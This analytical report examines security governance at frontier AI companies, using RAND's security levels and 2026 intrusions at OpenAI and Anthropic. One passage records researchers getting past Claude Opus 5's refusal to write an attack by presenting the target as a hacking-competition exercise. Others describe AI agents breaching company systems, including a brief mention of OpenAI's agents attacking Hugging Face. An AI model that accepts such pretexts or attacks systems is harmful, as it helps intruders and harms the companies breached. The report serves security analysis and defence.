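# Security governance at frontier AI companies: whether they can protect their own systems, and how outsiders can tell

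## What AI developers have to protect, and what security governance is

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Like any technology firm, they hold source code, customer records and staff passwords. They also hold assets that few other firms have, including models that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software.

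Security governance is the rules, duties and oversight that determine how a company protects its systems. Encryption, for example, is a technical protection, while governance covers who holds the key and who is accountable if it goes missing. Judging whether that governance is good enough requires knowing what the companies hold and who might try to steal or attack it.

### The assets

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, weights deserve the most care because a thief avoids the cost of training and the developer cannot undo a leak. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only its general design, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it, at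 an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

Algorithmic secrets are the know-how that goes into building models, such as a training recipe, a way of cleaning data or a technique for running a model more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares their theft with the theft of weights. Stolen weights give the thief one model that works right away. A stolen training method can improve model after model, but the thief needs computers, data and engineers to use it. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned the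 technique before its publication would have gained an advantage in every later generation of models. Algorithmic secrets are also harder to protect. Weights run to terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, while an idea is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal it in conversation.

Customer data means the conversations, documents and code that people and firms send to the models, along with account details. A leak harms the customers first, and the AI company cannot undo the exposure of, for example, a hospital's records. Many customers also connect the models to their own email and code repositories, so an attacker with a stolen credential can reach systems outside the AI company.

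Developers also have to protect access to restricted models, which are models, or less guarded versions of them, kept for vetted users. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, allows exemptions for trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests. Someone who takes over such an account gets, for a while, much of what stolen weights would give. The company can close the account and read its logs, which it cannot do with a copied file. But RAND lists distillation as a route of attack: the attacker trains a new model on the original's answers and can keep that model after losing access.

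Testing infrastructure is the set of machines a developer uses to test what a model can do, including hacking. An outsider who breaks in may find models without their usual safeguards, or alter the results the company uses to decide whether to release a model. If a model gets out, the people harmed are those outside the company whose computers it reaches.

Of the two RAND reports, the first covers weights and the second covers algorithmic secrets. Neither provides a scale for the other three assets, so a company could protect its weights well by the field's best-known measure and still leave its customers' data unprotected.

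### The attackers

Criminals mostly want money, and they range from hobbyists to organised syndicates. Their tools can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

Insiders are employees, contractors and suppliers' staff who already have access, so they have few defenses to get past. RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders pose a significant risk, though they disagreed about much else. An outsider may bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. Other insiders leak information by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to casual conversations and conference talks, where no technical control can fully prevent leaks.

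States have more money to spend on hacking than any other attacker. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND. The FBI's director implied in 2023 that China has more than 175,000 hackers, though he was testifying to the committee that sets his budget, so the figure deserves some caution. Intrusions by states and other advanced groups mostly go on for years before anybody discovers them. When a company reports no theft by a state, outsiders therefore can't tell from that alone whether none occurred or the company failed to notice. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, conclude that no single company can handle such threats alone.

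The gap between states and other attackers may be shrinking. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations.

The last item on the list is a company's own software agents, which are programs built on its models that write code, run commands and call other systems with little supervision. An agent whose password gives it more access than its task needs can do as much damage as an intruder. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank the field's priorities, and a framework for what agents may access came third. Four of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell security testing or agent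 monitoring, so they have a commercial interest in the result. But Anthropic, which would have to pay for such controls, shares the concern. Its policy counts AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company wants to monitor.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level for each. A system at a given level could probably keep attackers of the corresponding class away from the weights.

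| Level | Attacker that defines it | Examples of attackers | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights on servers only, supplier checks, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that hinder copying, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
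| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Specialised hardware at every external interface, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The few operations that the strongest states put first | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

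Each level includes everything below it. Protection against insiders starts only at SL3, so a company at SL2 might keep out professional hackers and still lose its weights to one angry employee. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. It describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as "likely" able to thwart their attackers, but says only that one could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and thought that getting there would likely take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level.

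RAND's scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them on the staff of frontier AI companies, so some of the companies being assessed helped to shape the scale. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND offers its lists of measures as a benchmark for security teams and warns against treating them as a complete standard. Strengths in one area also don't make up for gaps in another. For example, excellent encryption doesn't protect the weights if a company keeps a second, less secure copy elsewhere.

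### What developers have promised

Google comes closest to stating a commitment in terms of RAND's security levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommends security level 2 for models that pass its first danger threshold for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that automates it, but says the whole field must adopt level 4 together. Level 2 is weak protection for a model with dangerous hacking skills, because RAND's SL2 does not cover threats from insiders.

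Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, made if-then commitments: if a model passed a capability threshold, stricter safeguards had to follow, including safeguards against weight theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI policy, the company had committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, and now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 accordingly separates the company's own plans from what the whole industry ought to do. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4, but its own plans are for protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its in-house standard.

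*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes ASL-3 as covering criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees and less targeted state programmes. Since May 2025, it has excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026). ASL-3 now looks like SL3 without the most difficult insiders.

Anthropic openly plans for less security than it thinks the industry needs. It argues that a developer who holds back alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument has some force for model weights, since a thief who can take an equally capable model from a less secure rival gains little by stealing Anthropic's. It doesn't apply to customer data, which is just as worth protecting however weak rivals' security is.

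The other three companies are vaguer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes an OpenAI passage that lists practices for its more dangerous models, from access management to auditing, but doesn't specify a RAND level. Meta limits access to its riskiest models to a small number of experts and adds protection against hacking as far as this is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which leaves Meta a lot of discretion. xAI describes its existing security as sufficient to stop a motivated non-state thief, which would put it somewhere near SL3 if that is right. None of the five companies commits in these texts, unilaterally and unconditionally, to SL4, the first level at which RAND expects a system to withstand most routine operations by leading states. Outside groups rate such policies, but these ratings cannot show what security a company has built.

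### Three functions of governance

Access review means regularly checking which people, suppliers and software may reach which systems, and removing access that nobody needs. If an engineer moves from the billing team to the research team in March and can still open customers' invoices in June, a working review finds that permission and removes it. The check applies the rule of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. RAND lists least privilege at SL1, its most basic security level. Following the rule is harder, because permissions accumulate and every removal slows somebody down. In October 2024 Anthropic described a strict version for model weights as a non-binding plan. Staff would get only temporary access, with the fewest permissions that would suffice, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval.

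Incident disclosure means telling affected parties, the authorities or the public about a security incident. A firm can tell these groups at very different times, so anyone who calls its disclosure prompt needs to specify which date they mean. For example, a parcel firm that loses a customer list might call the affected shops on Monday, notify the data-protection regulator on Thursday, and tell the public only when a newspaper asks about it months later.

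Outsiders also report flaws to the company. A bug bounty is a programme that permits outsiders to look for security flaws under set rules and pays them for reports. RAND expects one from SL2 upwards. The rules matter to these outsiders because the same probing without permission can be a crime.

Board oversight is the duty of a company's directors to ask about security, get accurate answers and act on them. The board of a regional bank, for instance, might ask the head of security every quarter for a list of serious flaws still open after 90 days, and hold up a new banking app until the list shrinks. A committee of managers can't replace this oversight, because executives are also responsible for meeting launch dates, which security work tends to delay. The plans Anthropic published in 2024 included such a committee, an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes. Since April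 2026, the company's policy has required regular briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that can appoint directors.

### What "adequate" means

A company's security is adequate to its position when the protection of each asset matches the attacker likely to want it and the harm its loss would do to other people. To test this for an asset, an assessor can name the strongest attacker with a realistic motive and work out what would happen to people outside the company if that attacker succeeded. The assessor then looks for evidence that the attacker would fail, or that the company would notice in time to limit the damage. A company fails this test if a lone hacker with modest means reaches something it claims to guard against syndicates, even if the hacker steals nothing.

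The definition has to include harm to other people because companies have little reason to count it themselves. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US systems of security rules, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Oversight bodies had set up these systems because they believed market forces alone would not produce sufficient safeguards. The paper also identifies a principle of proportionality, under which requirements rise with the risk a firm poses and allow for what it can manage. This allowance spares small firms an undue burden, but none of the five companies in this report is small.

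Compliance with the law is a weaker standard, mostly because the law still requires little. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal duties. The provisions of California's Senate Bill 53 reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore comply by setting itself modest targets and meeting them. Legally required audits may be stricter, depending on the standard the auditors apply.

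Matching the security of ordinary technology firms is also a weaker standard, and companies appeal to it whenever they point out that everyone suffers breaches. RAND's experts estimated how easily various attacks would succeed against an average technology company with widely available protections, which RAND equates with SL1, the level that stops amateurs. That risk may be tolerable for an online shoe store, where a thief gets addresses and some card numbers. If a company gave the same protection to a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, the harm from a theft would fall on people who never dealt with the company.

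Adequacy in this sense may require more than any company can deliver against the strongest states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect that protecting algorithmic secrets from such attackers could mean isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and remote work, and Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. It is unfair to blame a company for losing to an attacker no one knows how to stop, though one can still ask why it built something such an attacker would want before it could protect it. Companies do not have the same excuse for falling short of SL2, which according to RAND consists mainly of security fundamentals and current best practice, applied everywhere without blind spots.

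## Outside researchers reach OpenAI's code (July 2026)

On July 25, 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a small security start-up, got into OpenAI's monorepo, the single repository that holds most of the company's code. They had started less than 72 hours earlier, with a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum. They proposed one harmless change, told OpenAI what they had done, and later received $6,500.

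Most of what outsiders know about the intrusion comes from Hacktron, the security-testing company that carried it out. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes the events almost hour by hour. Hacktron benefits from a good story, but OpenAI confirmed the two central flaws to the Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint carried.

### From the forum to the monorepo

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini had spent a few months looking for flaws at frontier AI companies. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) places them in India. OpenAI lets people log into its forum with their OpenAI accounts, and the team suspected that whoever controlled the forum could use that login to get into other OpenAI services. On July 23 they found that the forum handled certain image files in a risky way, and they asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to turn this into an attack.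 According to Mint, they had a special version of the model for qualified security professionals. Several sessions still produced no attack that worked against the forum's normal protections.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of July 24, and by the next morning the model had solved the problem. It refused to write an attack on a remote server, so the researchers presented their own test forum as an exercise from a hacking competition. They then used the resulting program on OpenAI's forum.

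The researchers controlled the forum by about 6:00 on July 25, universal time, and sent OpenAI a first report between 8:00 and 10:00. Between 13:30 and 15:30 they took over the ChatGPT account of an employee who had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code on GitHub, a service that stores and manages software. They told Codex to open a pull request, a suggested change that the code's owners can accept or reject. The change would have added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (proof of concept) to a documentation file, and the researchers stopped there. OpenAI confirmed at 22:49 that it had fixed its side, about 14 hours after the first report.

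The work took little time or money. Hacktron says it took a few days for the AI agent and a few hours of human time. Digital Trends' *Experts used AI to break into OpenAI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the operation cost about $3,000. That figure is too high, because Hacktron says "less than $3,000" covered a two-month campaign against many companies, including OpenAI.

But the attackers had skills and access that most people lack. Hacktron itself says that skilled human guidance remained important, and few people have a model that Anthropic has opened up for security work. The access may be only a small advantage, though. The security firm ThreatDown told the Journal that criminals can buy illicit access to such accounts for as little as $800.

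### The access decisions along the way

The intruders passed through five points at which somebody had decided, or had failed to decide, what may reach what.

The researchers started with OpenAI's forum, which runs on software made and hosted by Discourse. That software used a shared library called libheif to read some image files, and its version of the library had a known flaw. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked Hacktron's account against the published security notices and found that the flaw and a fixed version of the library had both been public since May 19. The fix had not reached Debian, the operating system on which Discourse built its software. According to Hacktron, the library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before without labelling the change as a security fix, so Debian's maintainers may not have known that they needed it.

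Faster patching would have stopped the intruders, but Debian didn't publish the update for its current version until August 8. To patch sooner, somebody at Discourse or OpenAI would have had to check the forum's components against public lists of flaws. Running the image reader in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the server, might also have stopped them, and Discourse added one afterwards. A sandbox is not a sure remedy, since Hacktron says AI models helped it get past such restrictions at other companies.

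OpenAI deserves only a small part of the blame for this link. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, a page on the wider campaign, lists Slack, GitHub Enterprise and Meta's main products among those open to attack through image files. It is also sensible to outsource a help forum, provided a break-in there harms only the forum.

At OpenAI it did not, because of the sign-in tokens. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof that somebody has already logged in. When people signed into the forum with their OpenAI accounts, the forum's server held tokens for them, and those tokens also worked on ChatGPT. Token scope, which applies least privilege to logins, prevents this by limiting each token to the service that needs it. With that limit, the intruders could have used the forum's tokens to impersonate people only on the forum.

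This was the most important of the five links, and it was wholly OpenAI's responsibility. Hacktron argues that an intruder who compromised any service using the OpenAI login, whether OpenAI or a supplier ran it, would have gained the same access. OpenAI's repair supports that argument. The company told the Journal that it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. If OpenAI could do this within a day of the report, expense was probably not why it hadn't done so earlier. Anyone reviewing what software, as well as people, could reach should have asked why a help forum needed tokens that gave access to ChatGPT. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI ever held such a review.

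Some OpenAI employees logged into the forum with accounts that also gave access to company code. Multifactor login, one of RAND's most basic measures, does not protect against a stolen token, because the token is issued after the user passes that check. OpenAI could have required staff to use a separate account for public sites. It could also have accepted staff sessions only from company-managed computers, which would probably have made the tokens useless on the researchers' machines.

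The fourth decision was to let a ChatGPT account give access to so many other services. Users can connect Codex and ChatGPT to GitHub, Slack and email, so whoever takes over the account can instruct an assistant that already has access to them. The researchers did not need to break into GitHub. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, quotes Erik Avakian, a former head of information security for the state of Pennsylvania, who advises companies to look at the credential a coding agent uses before looking at the agent. He wants each agent to have its own identity, the narrowest permissions possible and credentials that expire quickly. With those limits, the hijacked account might still have been able to ask Codex for a change, but only in the few repositories where that agent had work to do. OpenAI could also have required fresh confirmation from the employee before Codex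 accessed internal code.

The repository came last. GitHub can restrict an agent to chosen repositories and let it read code without changing it. But as Plumb explains, these permissions apply to a whole repository, so a company cannot use them to show an agent one folder of a monorepo and hide another. Required reviews can stop a bad change from entering the code, but they do not limit what an intruder can read. To keep its most valuable code from a hijacked account, a company has to store that code in a separate repository. Engineers and coding agents then lose some of the benefit of a monorepo, which lets them work across all the code at once. OpenAI's exposure also depends on how many employees could read the monorepo. If all of them could, hijacking any staff account would have been enough to reach the code.

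The suggested change never became part of OpenAI's code. This is only weak evidence that its review process works, because the researchers had put their company's name in the text and were messaging people at OpenAI about it. A spy would have submitted something that looked like ordinary work from a trusted colleague's account.

### What Hacktron could have reached, and what OpenAI says it read

Hacktron says an intruder could have taken over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of anyone who had logged into the forum, without the user clicking on anything, and might then have reached code, Slack messages and email through connected services. *HEIF Heist* goes further and says the flaw could have let an intruder copy OpenAI's private repositories.

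OpenAI's description is much narrower. Its review of GitHub found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes, according to Mint. Metadata here would mean information about the repository, such as file names or who changed what and when.

The two accounts are mostly compatible, because Hacktron describes what an intruder could have taken and OpenAI describes what these intruders did take. They conflict on one point, since Hacktron says it showed its access without opening any internal code. The likely explanation is that Codex had to look at something to prepare the pull request and that the "code changes" in OpenAI's logs include some of this, which would make the disagreement minor.

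Hacktron's evidence does not settle the larger claim. The pull request proves that a hijacked account could reach the monorepo and propose changes to it. But Hacktron did not try to copy the repository, so it cannot know whether a download limit or an alarm would have interrupted a thief. OpenAI's finding does not settle this either, because it shows only that the researchers behaved well. The reported findings also cover only GitHub, not Slack, email or the private conversations in the employees' ChatGPT accounts.

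People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the monorepo holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets, and that they do not think it contains model weights. The sources are anonymous, but their view about the weights is plausible, since a company can easily store weights separately from its code. If they are right, the incident was less serious than one that gave access to the weights.

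### Whether OpenAI noticed

No public account states whether OpenAI detected the intrusion before Hacktron reported it. In its statement, OpenAI thanked the researchers for getting in touch, which suggests that it learned of the problem from them.

The first of the two events, the takeover of the forum, happened on Discourse's servers, where OpenAI may have had little to monitor. The researchers had also perfected their attack on a forum of their own, so they made few failed attempts on the real one. Across its campaign, Hacktron sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them, but it knows of only one company that detected the activity, the online-shopping platform Shopify. Other companies may have noticed without telling Hacktron.

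The second event is more revealing. When the researchers took over the employee's account, their first report had been with OpenAI for at least three and a half hours, and the stolen tokens still worked. It was Saturday, July 25, and the company may not have read the report yet or may have been working on a fix. By ordinary standards, 14 hours from report to fix is fast. But before the fix, an outsider used an employee's account to write to the company's main code store, and no source mentions an alarm. OpenAI could clear this up by disclosing whether it had an internal alert and, if so, when the first one came.

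Accounts also differ slightly on when Discourse fixed the flaw. Discourse told the Journal that it did so on July 25, the day it learned of the problem. Hacktron says Discourse replied on Sunday and had a fix ready by Monday, July 27. Discourse may have protected its own servers first and finished the general update later, though neither Discourse nor Hacktron says so.

### Rules, reward and publicity

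Hacktron sent its report through OpenAI's bug bounty, but part of its testing fell outside the programme. In a comment that Hacktron published, OpenAI says that it had explicitly excluded testing against the Discourse-hosted forum, and that the $6,500 was only for the finding on OpenAI's side. OpenAI had some reason for the exclusion, since a company can hardly authorise strangers to attack its supplier's servers, and Discourse takes reports through its own programme. But the exclusion also kept researchers who followed the rules from testing the route that turned out to matter, and it would not have stopped a criminal.

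Hacktron's reward was low by OpenAI's own scale, at 6.5 percent of the maximum. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reported that the company raised its top payment fivefold in March 2025, and OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* presents the increase as a commitment to "meaningful, high-impact security research". A route from a public forum to the company's code seems to fit that description. The reward was also a poor incentive, because a buyer of stolen secrets would presumably have paid far more. That holds even if the sum was defensible as payment for a single misconfigured login, or if OpenAI did not want to reward people for attacking a third party.

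Hacktron's Fabian Faessler says that OpenAI's chief information security officer at first called the team unprofessional but later apologised, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI has since hired Hacktron. Zhang announces in *Partnering with OpenAI* that Hacktron's researchers will look for flaws in OpenAI's systems, starting with its connections to third-party services. Hiring them is a sensible response to this particular failure, but it also gives Hacktron a business reason to be polite about OpenAI.

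The public heard nothing for almost eight weeks. Hacktron's *Media*, a dated list of coverage, shows the first press reports appearing on September 17. Such a delay is normal when other companies still have to fix the same library, and Hacktron was coordinating with several. But people with forum accounts learned about the risk from the intruders and the newspapers, unless OpenAI had written to them privately, which no source reports.

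### What a hostile team could have done

The intrusion shows that on July 25, 2026, a path led from a public website to OpenAI's internal code, and that three skilled people could find and use it within three days. They resemble the capable but only moderately committed groups that RAND's SL2 should stop. RAND's scale measures the protection of model weights, so the case does not show that OpenAI's protection of its weights falls below SL2. But states and rival companies want OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, many of which are in its internal code, and for at least that day a far weaker attacker could reach that code. By the standard of adequacy set out above, OpenAI's protection of these secrets was inadequate, even though nobody is known to have stolen anything.

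It is unknown whether OpenAI would have caught a thief. A hostile intruder would not have filed a report, and nothing made public so far suggests that the tokens would have stopped working without one. OpenAI's monitoring might well have caught someone copying a large repository, since that leaves more traces than a single pull request. But a patient intruder could have asked Codex a few ordinary-looking questions a day about how a training method works.

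Company code often contains passwords and keys for other systems. An intruder who found some in OpenAI's code could have used them to get further, perhaps to customer data. Hacktron was right not to try this. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what else an intruder could have reached with those accounts and that code, because finding out would require OpenAI's own records.

It is also unclear whether anyone had reached the code before the researchers did. Neither company says how long the forum's tokens had worked on ChatGPT, and the library's flaw had been public for two months. Revoking the tokens shut out anyone who still held one, but an earlier intruder could already have read the code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence after this intrusion and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging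 Face. He said the engineers had found and fixed "a number of serious issues", but not what the issues were or whether the search had turned up any sign of an earlier intruder.

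## Two ways into Anthropic through its suppliers (2026)

Hacktron's route into OpenAI began at a forum that another company hosted. Anthropic had two intrusions in 2026, both through outside firms. In April, someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor helped a small online group use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. In October, the Washington Post reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, had reached Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in business software supplied by other firms.

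A supplier here is any outside firm whose people or software can reach a company's systems or hold its data. The company chooses what a supplier may reach but doesn't run the supplier's security, so a supplier's mistake can expose something the company itself guards well. Companies other than AI developers face the same risk. In April the cloud platform Vercel disclosed that intruders had got into its internal systems through Context.ai, an outside tool that one of its employees used (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

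### Mythos Preview, April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. The model's abilities justified the restriction. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the model also completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack that typically takes professionals days.

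Bloomberg first reported the unauthorised access on Tuesday, April 21. Its source said a handful of people in a private group on Discord, a chat platform, had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. The group looks for unreleased AI models. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access still worked two weeks after it began.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group a way into an environment that a supplier used. To find the model, the group used data stolen in a separate breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the data revealed how Anthropic had named and stored earlier models. The group guessed the new model's address from that pattern.

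Intruders had breached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other hackers had already compromised, and had allegedly taken about four terabytes of data. The compromise of LiteLLM therefore helped strangers find a restricted model at Anthropic.

Anthropic's predictable naming was a small part of the problem. Addresses leak easily through emails, logs and screenshots, and a well-protected service keeps out even people who know its address. The group should have failed at the next step, when the model's server checked whether the user was allowed to use that model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly criticizes Anthropic for relying on suppliers' environments to restrict the model instead of on technical controls.

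The check could have failed in two ways. The contractor's login may have worked on models that the contractor's job didn't require, or the contractor may have had permission to use Mythos Preview and shared it with friends. Bloomberg's account points to the first, because someone with permission would hardly have needed to guess the address. If so, Anthropic let a credential meant for one purpose work for another, much as OpenAI did with its forum tokens.

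Anthropic does not seem to have noticed the group's activity either. To avoid attracting attention, the group asked only for simple things such as websites. A monitoring system that searches for dangerous requests would have found none, but one that checked the model's users against the approved list could have caught the group on the first day. Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), took this failure as a sign that Anthropic was restricting the model mostly because it lacked computing capacity. He argued that if the model were as dangerous as the marketing implied, it would be "wildly irresponsible" not to have world-class detection. But Mozilla's results suggest that the danger was real. If so, his argument is a criticism of Anthropic's monitoring.

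Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its suppliers' environments. According to SiliconANGLE (2026) and other outlets, Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. That is reassuring about weights and customer data, but the group wanted access to the model, which was available from inside the supplier's environment. Tom's Hardware reports that the breach may also have exposed other unreleased models, though Anthropic has not confirmed this.

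The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access. The claim that the group did no hacking is weaker, because it comes from someone close to the group who had good reason to make its conduct sound harmless. Anthropic should be able to check that claim against its own records of what the group asked the model to do.

In April, according to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. More than six months later, it does not appear to have published any findings from its investigation, and the supplier remains unnamed. Anthropic may have had good reasons to stay silent in the first weeks, such as a police inquiry or a dispute with the supplier, but by now it could say when the access ended and what it found in the logs.

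David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and a state's ability to do something doesn't prove that it did. He argued more convincingly that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. A developer that shares a restricted model this widely has to control access person by person, because it cannot count on every partner and contractor to keep a secret.

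The known harm from the April case is small. But hobbyists with one helpful insider at a supplier used a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public to keep others safe. By this report's standard, Anthropic's protection of that access was inadequate. A criminal group with the same access could have spent two weeks looking for flaws in other people's software, and closing the account could not have undone that.

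### Cathedral, October

Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's short-lived cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral in 2026. The company tested Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's bug bounty and in early October reported its findings. It also told the makers of the flawed software, whose names remain secret for security reasons, according to Inc. Russia. The public learned of the case on October 26, when the Washington Post described a draft of Cathedral's report.

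According to that draft, Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The agents exploited flaws in software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration.

Neither company has given technical details, so how a flaw in sales software could give an intruder access to staff chat is partly guesswork. Companies often connect their sales and chat programs. For example, a sales program may store a token that lets it post a message in Slack when a customer signs a contract. If the token also allows reading, an intruder who controls the sales program can read whatever the token covers. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI start-up Cognition, studied the findings at the Post's request and said that connecting outside applications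 to company systems is a severe problem across the industry, which fits this explanation.

Anthropic confirmed part of Cathedral's account, saying that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). These systems held business contacts at customers and partners and some basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude.

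"Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," an Anthropic spokesperson said, as quoted in Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Anthropic said that it shut off the access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. According to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, it also switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the fixes, and it informed federal officials.

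Anthropic also complained that Cathedral's researchers had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers' software, had exaggerated the consequences for national security, and had broken the bug bounty's rules by not disclosing everything they did inside the systems. Cathedral's report says that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

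These last two claims could both be true, since Cathedral might have opened very few files and still left some of its steps out of its report. Leaving them out would be a serious fault, because a company that invites outsiders to test its systems needs their full account to find and repair everything they touched. The complaint implies that Anthropic found activity Cathedral hadn't mentioned, which would mean that Anthropic's logs, or its suppliers', recorded at least some of what the agents did.

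The 12 hours and the several days are also compatible if Cathedral started counting when the agents turned to the suppliers' software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says that people made the failed attempts and AI agents made the successful one. Other accounts of the Post's story don't draw that contrast, so the case is poor evidence that agents succeed where people fail. The several days are mildly encouraging about the security of Anthropic's own software, though the claim is Anthropic's and a state could spend much longer on an attack.

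### Weighing the two accounts

Cathedral benefits from an alarming report. It sells security services to the US government, three federal agencies have recently given it contracts, and investors already value it at $1.4 billion. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, used to be the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. A week after the Post's story, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, announced that Cathedral would help test its defences.

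Anthropic had an equally good reason to play the intrusion down, because it was planning to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for the offering is dated October 26, and TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* notes that news of the intrusion came only hours after the filing. The share sale also gave Anthropic a reason to be accurate, since investors can sue a company that misleads them. An outright lie about the weights is therefore unlikely, but a statement carefully worded to play the intrusion down is still possible.

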